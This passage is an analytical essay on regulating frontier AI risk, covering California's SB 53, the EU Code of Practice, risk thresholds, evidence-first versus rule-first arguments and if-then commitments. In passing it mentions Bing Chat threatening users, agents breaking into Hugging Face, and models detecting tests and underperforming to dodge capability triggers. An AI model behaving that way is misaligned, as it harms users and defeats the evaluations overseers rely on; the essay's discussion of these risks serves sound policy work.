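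A company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since it is hard to violate a commitment that contains nothing measurable. Large developers also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal models, but these are exempt from public-records requests, so outside researchers can't obtain them that way.

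The EU asks for more analysis. The safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers the most advanced models. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting describe the Code, in a statement, as a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign must carry out risk modelling. The Code defines this in terms of "pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialize", as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Companies must then estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk they have identified. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the steps inform one another. For example, the risk model should guide the choice of tests, and monitoring after release should feed back into the analysis.

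AI Frontiers calls this a major advance on what companies had been doing, which seems right. But the Code lets companies express the estimate in words, such as "unlikely" or "high", instead of numbers. Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a particular method, so two developers could assess identical models, reach opposite conclusions and both comply.

### How far companies quantify risk

SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They often described their thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without measurable conditions. Several judged their risk relative to competitors',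 which could let standards fall across the industry.

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Companies could therefore greatly improve their governance by copying one another, but would have to develop much of the risk analysis themselves.

These scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. SaferAI also has a stake in the subject. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the ratings, led the work on SaferAI's method of quantitative risk modelling, so it isn't surprising that the criteria reward numerical risk tolerances. But anyone can check whether the frameworks' thresholds contain numbers, and evidently most of them don't.

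### Access, skill and conflicts of interest

Nobody is ideally placed to make the estimate. The four main candidates have different weaknesses:

| Assessor | Access | Skill | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Full access to their models and records | Strong on AI, weaker on crime and disease | They profit from releasing the model |
| Government institutes | Voluntary in Britain; possible access to secret intelligence | Strong if they can afford the staff | Governments want growth, and the institutes need companies' cooperation |
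| Independent auditors | Whatever the developer or the law allows | Uneven | The developer often pays them |
| Expert panels | Mostly published evidence | Broadest | Members of a small field often work together or with developers |

Developers have to be involved because they know the most about their models. But the 737 MAX shows the danger of letting a manufacturer decide how serious its own product's failures are. Former AI company employees told a British parliamentary committee that commercial pressures, contracts and financial penalties can discourage staff from raising concerns, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. Few companies have strong internal checks either, and seven of the 12 that SaferAI rated scored zero on internal audit.

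Government institutes have less to gain from a release than developers do. A British government answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* says that AISI has tested more than 30 models and that its findings have led developers to change models before release. However, ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that AISI has no statutory power and that British regulators can't test a model before release or block it. Funding is another constraint, as the American equivalent gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. An institute that suggests safeguards to developers may also end up judging its own advice.

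Outside audits have wide support among specialists. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 possible measures. The three that stood out were third-party audits before release, risk assessments before release, and sharing information about incidents and security. But an auditor who depends on a developer for future work has a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor and making the developer pay.

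Expert panels are better for questions that no company can answer from its records, such as how many people want to start an epidemic. But they aren't automatically independent. Besides his roles in the international report and the UN panel, Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups behind the EU Code. Public bodies can have commercial ties too. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from a House of Commons committee, raised a conflict of interest over the chair of a public research agency taking a role at Anthropic.

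It's probably best to divide the estimate according to who has the evidence. Developers can supply test results and incident records, which auditors can check. Police and intelligence agencies know more about would-be attackers. A public body should then publish one set of figures for everything that doesn't depend on a particular model. Otherwise each developer could choose whichever figures suited it, and two companies with identical models could fall on opposite sides of a 1% limit on epidemic risk just by assuming different numbers of biology PhDs would attempt an attack.

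### The Commons committee's division of labour

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards in *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), starting with the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds. As SCL summarises the committee's proposal, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training or testing, and delay or ban a release.

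Letting ministers set the limit differs a little from practice in other industries. Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk for nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and companies must then prove that they meet it. Giving the decision to ministers makes it easier for voters to hold someone responsible, but it also exposes the limit to political pressure, particularly from a government that hopes AI will make the country richer.

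Companies may share more with AISI if it is kept separate from the regulator, because it couldn't punish them. Partly for this reason, NASA runs the confidential reporting system for American pilots instead of the aviation regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also argues that AISI should be an independent technical body and not a regulator. But separate assessors may be slower to respond to regulators' needs, as the Red Book committee warned. The British plan would work better if the regulator could require AISI to answer particular questions by a deadline.

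It also depends on ministers being specific. If they declare only that "serious" risks are unacceptable, AISI or the regulator will have to decide what counts as serious, and officials rather than ministers will make the political choice.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has so far endorsed only part of this approach. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles for an international agreement, including that independent experts can check how developers manage risk. None sets a numerical limit. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. In the meantime, Burnham has offered companies AISI's help with evaluating their models, which leaves the testing voluntary.

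### Do numbers hide value choices?

Budish (2021) argues in *AI's Risky Business* that putting numbers on AI risk creates "false certainty". He thinks the decision to quantify affects which harms, evidence and experts count. He prefers a qualitative approach based on discussion among everyone affected, even though the results would be less predictable.

SB 53's definition supports part of his argument. It counts a serious injury the same as a death. If legislators thought that harming 50 people was as bad as losing $1 billion of property, they valued each casualty at $20 million, but nothing in the law explains why. A threshold in casualties and dollars also leaves out most of the harms that the Joint Committee on Human Rights raises in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), such as the disproportionate effect of prisoner-profiling software on Black and minority ethnic people.

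But words such as "significant" make value choices harder to see than numbers do. Justice Stevens's two examples in the benzene case differed by a factor of a million, and the threshold for "significant" could fall almost anywhere between them. Two legislators could vote for the same ban on "significant" risks while disagreeing a thousandfold about what it prohibits. That vagueness helps a bill pass, but it leaves the choice to a judge or a company's lawyers. The Dutch limits on industrial accidents are numbers, so anyone who dislikes them can at least see which figure to dispute.

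Budish's argument is stronger for harms that are hard to count, but not all of these need a risk threshold. ITPro reports that the human rights committee wants to ban some uses of AI, including subliminal techniques, because they are incompatible with human rights. Parliament could pass such a ban without estimating how often the harm occurs.

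## Should rule-making wait for the numbers?

Whether to wait depends mostly on the kind of rule. A rule that makes companies test their models and report incidents is fairly cheap and helps produce the numbers, so it makes little sense to delay it until they exist. Waiting is easier to defend for an expensive rule that would be hard to repeal, unless the harm in the meantime would be permanent. Courts enforce a requirement that some agencies find a significant risk before regulating, but legislatures are mostly free to choose whether to wait.

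### The case for evidence first

Days before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, 17 researchers published a statement on how governments should approach AI. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, reason roughly as follows:

1. A major law can do more harm than good if legislators don't understand the risk it addresses.
2. Researchers still understand AI's risks poorly and disagree about which ones matter most.
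3. "Highly committal" policies therefore need strong evidence.
4. Until that evidence exists, governments should concentrate on producing it.

Well-meant changes do sometimes backfire, as the switch from lead to MTBE in petrol did. The second premise is also hard to dispute when the top of SaferAI's range for a single ransomware scenario is 200 times the bottom. The third premise is weak because the signatories don't define "highly committal" or explain how strong the evidence must be. The term surely covers a ban on new models and not a registration form, but it is unclear whether it covers SB 1047, which mixed light duties with heavy ones.

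Bommasani and colleagues favour more transparency, incident reports and early-warning tests, and think a registry of capable models might help, so their statement is not a case against all regulation. They also propose a "blueprint" that would match possible findings, such as a specific dangerous capability, to policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a finding is could still agree on how to respond to it.

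Some opponents of early regulation set a stricter test. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the investor Martin Casado, who wants no departure from existing rules until we understand AI's marginal risks compared with those of other computer systems. It also quotes a letter against SB 1047 from Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties and feared for American competitiveness. Casado's condition could block even a reporting rule, which would be self-defeating wherever companies hold the data that outsiders need to measure the marginal risk.

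### The case against waiting

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a biased sample. They give several reasons:

- Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why.
- Researchers study what they can easily measure. They can spot a model's openly offensive statements more easily than its subtler biases.
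- A disaster that hasn't happened leaves no record. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded on the tenth.
- AI companies produce and fund much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023.

If legislators demand strong evidence from a biased sample, they will neglect some risks, no matter how serious. Waiting doesn't necessarily correct the bias, because companies have reasons not to create the evidence. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice warning businesses that if an engineer describes a design's dangers in an email, an opposing lawyer may later show it to a jury.

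All the biases on their list hide harm, but evidence can also exaggerate it. Experts greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices in the 2025 laboratory trial. So a biased sample is a reason to collect better evidence, not in itself a reason to assume the risk is high.

Casper and colleagues mostly accept this, but they distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, while process regulation governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They concede that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules improve understanding.

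The same distinction affects how accurate a threshold has to be. If a compute threshold decides who must register a model, a mistake means some unnecessary paperwork, but if it decides who may release one, a mistake could keep a useful product off the market or let a dangerous one through.

The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Both want more disclosure and would demand better evidence for stricter rules. But Casper and colleagues want legislators to require the disclosure now, while the 2024 statement leaves who must disclose what for further study. They also object that the statement's milestones are too vague. If nobody can tell when a milestone has been met, legislators can wait indefinitely. One milestone is a taxonomy of AI risks, and Casper and colleagues point out that a large one already existed.

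They also accuse five of the 17 signatories of leaving out ties to companies that regulation might affect. A note added to the statement in October 2024 acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them. Readers should have had that information, but it doesn't refute the argument, which people with no such ties also make.

The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) argues that a disaster can be predictable even if nothing like it has happened before. Its example is Mount St Helens, which geologists expected to erupt although it had been quiet for more than a century. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because geologists had studied many other eruptions and could measure the mountain. The essay's better argument is that reporting requirements make sense even if today's safety tests are worthless, because the reports would help people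 design better tests.

### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Opponents of waiting often cite two industries that used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. One is the tobacco industry. Strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the early 1950s. In the California report on frontier AI, Bommasani and colleagues write that tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger while the companies paid for public statements that stressed doubt. The US Surgeon General formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1964. A year later, according to Casper and colleagues, a cancer doctor told Congress not to act without "reasonably positive evidence".

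S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, helped with the company's campaign and later regretted it. He wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

The oil industry's record is similar. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. Researchers later found that 63% to 83% of ExxonMobil's own projections of global warming had been accurate, yet the company publicly called such projections speculative. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer was still arguing that the science was too uncertain for drastic action. Britain's Stern Review later estimated that unchecked climate change would cost at least 5% of world output a year, against about 1% for cutting emissions.

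These cases show that "we need more research" can be a delaying tactic, but not that it always is. People remember tobacco and oil because the warnings proved right, so we can't use them to estimate how often early warnings are wrong. Researchers could also count the people smoking was already killing, whereas nobody has counted deaths from loss of control of AI. The California report says it doesn't mean to suggest that AI companies share the tobacco and oil companies' motives.

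In both industries, though, companies had good numbers and hid them. Governments could have required the companies to disclose their findings, and checked them, so they didn't have to choose between acting in ignorance and waiting for science. The two histories therefore support disclosure rules much more strongly than they support an early ban.

### Two dilemmas

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, governments can change its course easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people depend on it and changing it is slow and expensive.

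The internet is a good example. Its designers wrote the basic rules for a small community of users who trusted one another. Researchers were warning about poor computer security in the 1970s, and in 1988 a student's program meant to count machines spread out of control and disrupted 5% to 10% of the computers on the internet within a day. By then the design was hard to change, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments had missed the chance to build in better security. But tighter control could have made the early internet less useful, so not acting may have seemed sensible at the time.

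The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" between acting on thin evidence and waiting for more. It warns that a sudden leap in AI's abilities during the wait could make the harm impossible to prevent. This dilemma is closely related to Collingridge's, but it is mainly about AI advancing faster than researchers can study it, while Collingridge's is mainly about losing the power to change a technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that testing models reliably before release had become harder, so waiting a year doesn't guarantee better evidence.

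Collingridge's advice was to prefer decisions that are easy and cheap to correct. This applies to rules as well as to technologies.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule on frontier AI would cost $3 billion a year and halve the expected losses from some kind of accident. Without the rule, those losses are either $10 billion a year (the high case) or $0.1 billion a year (the low case), and a free study will show which within two years. Should parliament adopt the rule before the study ends?

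In the high case, the rule prevents $5 billion of losses a year, for a net gain of $2 billion. In the low case it prevents only $0.05 billion, for a net loss of $2.95 billion. If *p* is the probability of the high case, adopting the rule during the study pays when:

2*p* > 2.95(1 − *p*), or *p* > 2.95/4.95 ≈ 60%

A large expected loss isn't enough to justify adopting the rule now. If the high case is 50% likely, expected losses are about $5 billion a year, well above the cost of the rule. But the rule would prevent only half of those losses, which is less than it costs, so parliament should wait. Once the study ends, parliament adopts the rule only in the high case, which is worth $1 billion a year on average. The study is therefore clearly worth doing, and the dispute is only about what to do in the two years before it ends.

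The 60% figure assumes that parliament can undo any mistake after the study. To see what happens if it can't, we can add up the costs and benefits over the two years of the study and the ten years after it, ignoring interest.

| Assumption | High case must be at least this likely |
|---|---|
| Parliament can undo either mistake | 60% |
| In the high case, waiting causes $10 billion of permanent harm | 30% |
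| In the high case, waiting causes $50 billion of permanent harm | 10% |
| In the low case, the rule stays in force for ten more years | 90% |
| Waiting causes $10 billion of permanent harm, and the rule would stay for ten more years | 72% |

A developer might cause permanent harm by publishing a dangerous model during the study, since nobody can recall the copies. If the rule would have prevented $10 billion of such harm, adopting it early gains $14 billion in the high case instead of $4 billion, while the loss in the low case is still $5.9 billion. The required probability of the high case is then 5.9/(5.9 + 14), or about 30%.

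A rule that is hard to repeal has the opposite effect. If an unnecessary rule lasts 12 years instead of two, it wastes $35.4 billion instead of $5.9 billion, and the required probability rises to 90%. Two legislators who agree that the high case is 50% likely could therefore still vote differently, depending on whether they worry more about an irreversible accident or a law that can't be undone.

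Now suppose that nobody can do the study because companies hold the data. A reporting rule would settle the question in two years and cost $0.1 billion a year, or $0.2 billion in total. Without the reports, parliament would never act. In the high case, the reports would lead parliament to adopt the main rule, which would bring a gain of $20 billion over the following ten years. The reporting rule is therefore worth its cost if the high case is more than 1% likely.

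In practice, the reports might not settle the question. If they had only a one-in-four chance of doing so, the required probability would be 4%. If parliament also acted on a clear finding only a quarter of the time, it would be 16%. Reporting would still be much easier to justify than the main rule, but its value depends on somebody using the results.

### The economics of irreversible choices

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that a government that expects to learn more later should be more reluctant to do something it can't undo. For example, a government that leaves a valley alone this year can still build a dam there next year, but if it floods the valley and then learns that the valley was valuable, it can't get it back. Keeping options open has value even for someone who cares only about average results.

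The principle doesn't automatically favour regulation or waiting, because publishing a powerful model is hard to undo, and so is a law that creates a new agency and a compliance industry. Legislators have to judge which would be harder to reverse.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a technology like AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some sectors are stuck with it. A sector should switch only when:

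gain from switching now > chance that disaster strikes × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

A disaster seems less likely with each year that passes without one. The model starts with a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen and assumes that it would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best path in the model is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. When the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years, and the model implies that no sector should switch for roughly the first 18.

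When the new technology grows at 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth means adoption should be slower, because the model assumes that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters relatively little. The result reverses for uses whose possible damage is small compared with their benefits.

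These timetables are not forecasts. The 20% is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, so it is the kind of number Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that the model's inputs are hugely uncertain and call for better measurement. It is also too late to hold back everywhere, since at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A more practical result is what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, in which sectors where a disaster would do little damage can use the technology freely, while the most dangerous uses are delayed until it looks safer.

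The model also assumes that society learns about the danger simply as time passes. Joshua Gans considers the case where people discover harms only by using AI in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Slower adoption then also slows learning, which generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can later stop using the technology. In the worked example, a rule that prevented the study would be as hard to justify as one that stayed in force for ten unnecessary years, because parliament would never learn that it should repeal the rule. The high case would again have to be about 90% likely to justify such a rule.

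People learn about AI both by using it and by taking time to study it. Companies discovered some of their agents' misbehaviour only by running them, but researchers also need time to repeat a laboratory trial or read the logs. Learning by use is a reasonable way to find out that a chatbot gives bad tax advice, but a terrible way to find out whether a model can help someone start an epidemic.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a regulator that caps how much a company may scale up its technology in each period and raises the cap as evidence arrives. A company below the cap pays nothing and can go more slowly if it privately learns of a danger. They prove that such a cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how much risk it likes to take. Among policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would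 never have a reason to abandon later.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof doesn't settle where a regulator should set the cap, how to measure a technology's scale or how to catch cheats, and they leave those questions to democratic debate. They also judge that the 2023 letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a lot. They wrote this shortly before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Even without that incident, a few years without significant harm would be weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

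### Study first, then rule

Waiting for a study's results is sensible if the harm is reversible and the study has a deadline. California's expert group took nine months, and several of its recommendations soon became law. Five of the 17 signatories of the 2024 statement, including Bommasani, worked on the group's report. The group counted simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, along with harms already observed. A legislature that accepts such evidence will usually not have to wait as long.

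The strongest objection to waiting is that the study may never end, or may leave out options its members dislike. *Regulating AI* (2026), an analysis of American states' policy reports, found that industry had disproportionate influence in the committees and that the reports hardly considered slowing or refusing AI adoption. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind rejects waiting for conclusive evidence of severe harms, but defers addressing some risks until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities. Deferring them is safe only if safety research keeps up with the capabilities, as the company expects.

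Passing a law after the study would also take time. In the worked example, if parliament needed two more years to agree on a rule, the country would lose another $4 billion in the high case.

### Rule first, then study

Regulating first makes most sense when even a brief delay could cause permanent harm. The government can relax the rule later if the danger turns out to be small. A stricter version bars developers from releasing a model until they have shown that it is safe.

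The main objection is that governments often don't relax rules. Companies that have paid to comply may defend an unnecessary rule because it keeps out new competitors. The rule can also make evidence against it hard to find, because nobody sees what would have happened without it.

Legislators can write an expiry date into the rule, as Hawley and Blumenthal did for their proposed testing programme. In the example, a rule that reliably expired after two years would bring the required probability back from 90% to 60%. But an expiry date creates the opposite danger, that the study confirms the high case and the rule still lapses because parliament is too divided to renew it.

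### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for regulation that would produce evidence without singling out any particular risk. They fall roughly into four groups:

- To learn who is building what, governments can require developers to register frontier models, describe their basic features and intended uses, and report their computing resources.
- To learn how dangerous the models are, they can require internal risk assessments, independent assessments, plans for reducing risk, and descriptions of security measures and shutdown procedures.
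- To learn what happens after release, they can require monitoring reports, incident reports and labels on AI-generated content.
- To make the information useful, they can set up a government institute, publish redacted documents, protect whistleblowers and let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers.

By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of these by February 2025, and Britain and the US only one each, a government institute. California's SB 53 has since added several at state level.

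Casper and colleagues argue that the burden is light because the largest developers had already promised to do much of this voluntarily. A registration form is a light burden, but independent assessments take time and could delay a release. They also answer the complaint that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later. If it does, they say, it will be because the information persuaded people, and a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. This is mostly convincing, though it may still be better to respond to a frightening report with a better study than with a hasty law.

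A more serious objection is that lawmakers may require disclosure and then go no further, and tobacco is the best evidence for it. The first American rule on cigarettes, in 1966, required one line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning, and fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. Weaker federal regulation then overrode stronger state efforts. Legislators could say they had acted, and companies could say they had warned their customers. A federal AI law that required only safety reports and overrode stricter state laws could have the same effect.

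Companies can also overwhelm a regulator with the evidence it asked for. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which regulated companies use the volume and complexity of information to gain control over decisions. A thousand-page safety report, for example, can hide a problem. Regulators can limit this by requiring a few comparable figures, such as blocked and successful break-in attempts per thousand runs, and by paying independent experts to check them.

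### Rules that a finding triggers

Legislators can also agree on a response before they have the evidence. Such agreements are often called if-then commitments, and the trigger is usually a capability threshold. For example, if a model can replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer must be able to stop determined users from getting that advice and thieves from stealing the model. Until a test detects that capability, the developer only has to plan and test.

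The 2024 statement proposes essentially this approach. It appeals to both sides because someone who thinks the capability is decades away should expect the rule to impose almost no burden. It also removes the delay between a finding and a law. During the SB 1047 debate, an article in Transformer warned that legislation might take another 24 months after a model crossed the capability threshold.

The article's preferred version would require companies to write and follow their own commitments, with government guidance, because nobody yet knew enough to set the details in law. That was reasonable in 2024, but it lets companies choose vague triggers, as they have in many of their safety frameworks. A government could start with company-written triggers and replace them as standards improve.

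The strongest objection is that the trigger may not activate when it should. Analysts may have chosen the wrong capability, or a model may detect that it is being tested and underperform. Even when the evidence is good, a company with a product to sell will look for reasons to dispute it. If a law requires proof of danger before it imposes safeguards, any uncertainty about the danger will delay them.

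Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring safeguards when the risk is uncertain. In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model was dangerous, because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. A law could similarly require safeguards from an agreed date unless the developer has ruled out the capability. Like a limit on the upper end of a risk range, this would give developers a reason to pay for better evidence, though someone other than the developer should design the tests.
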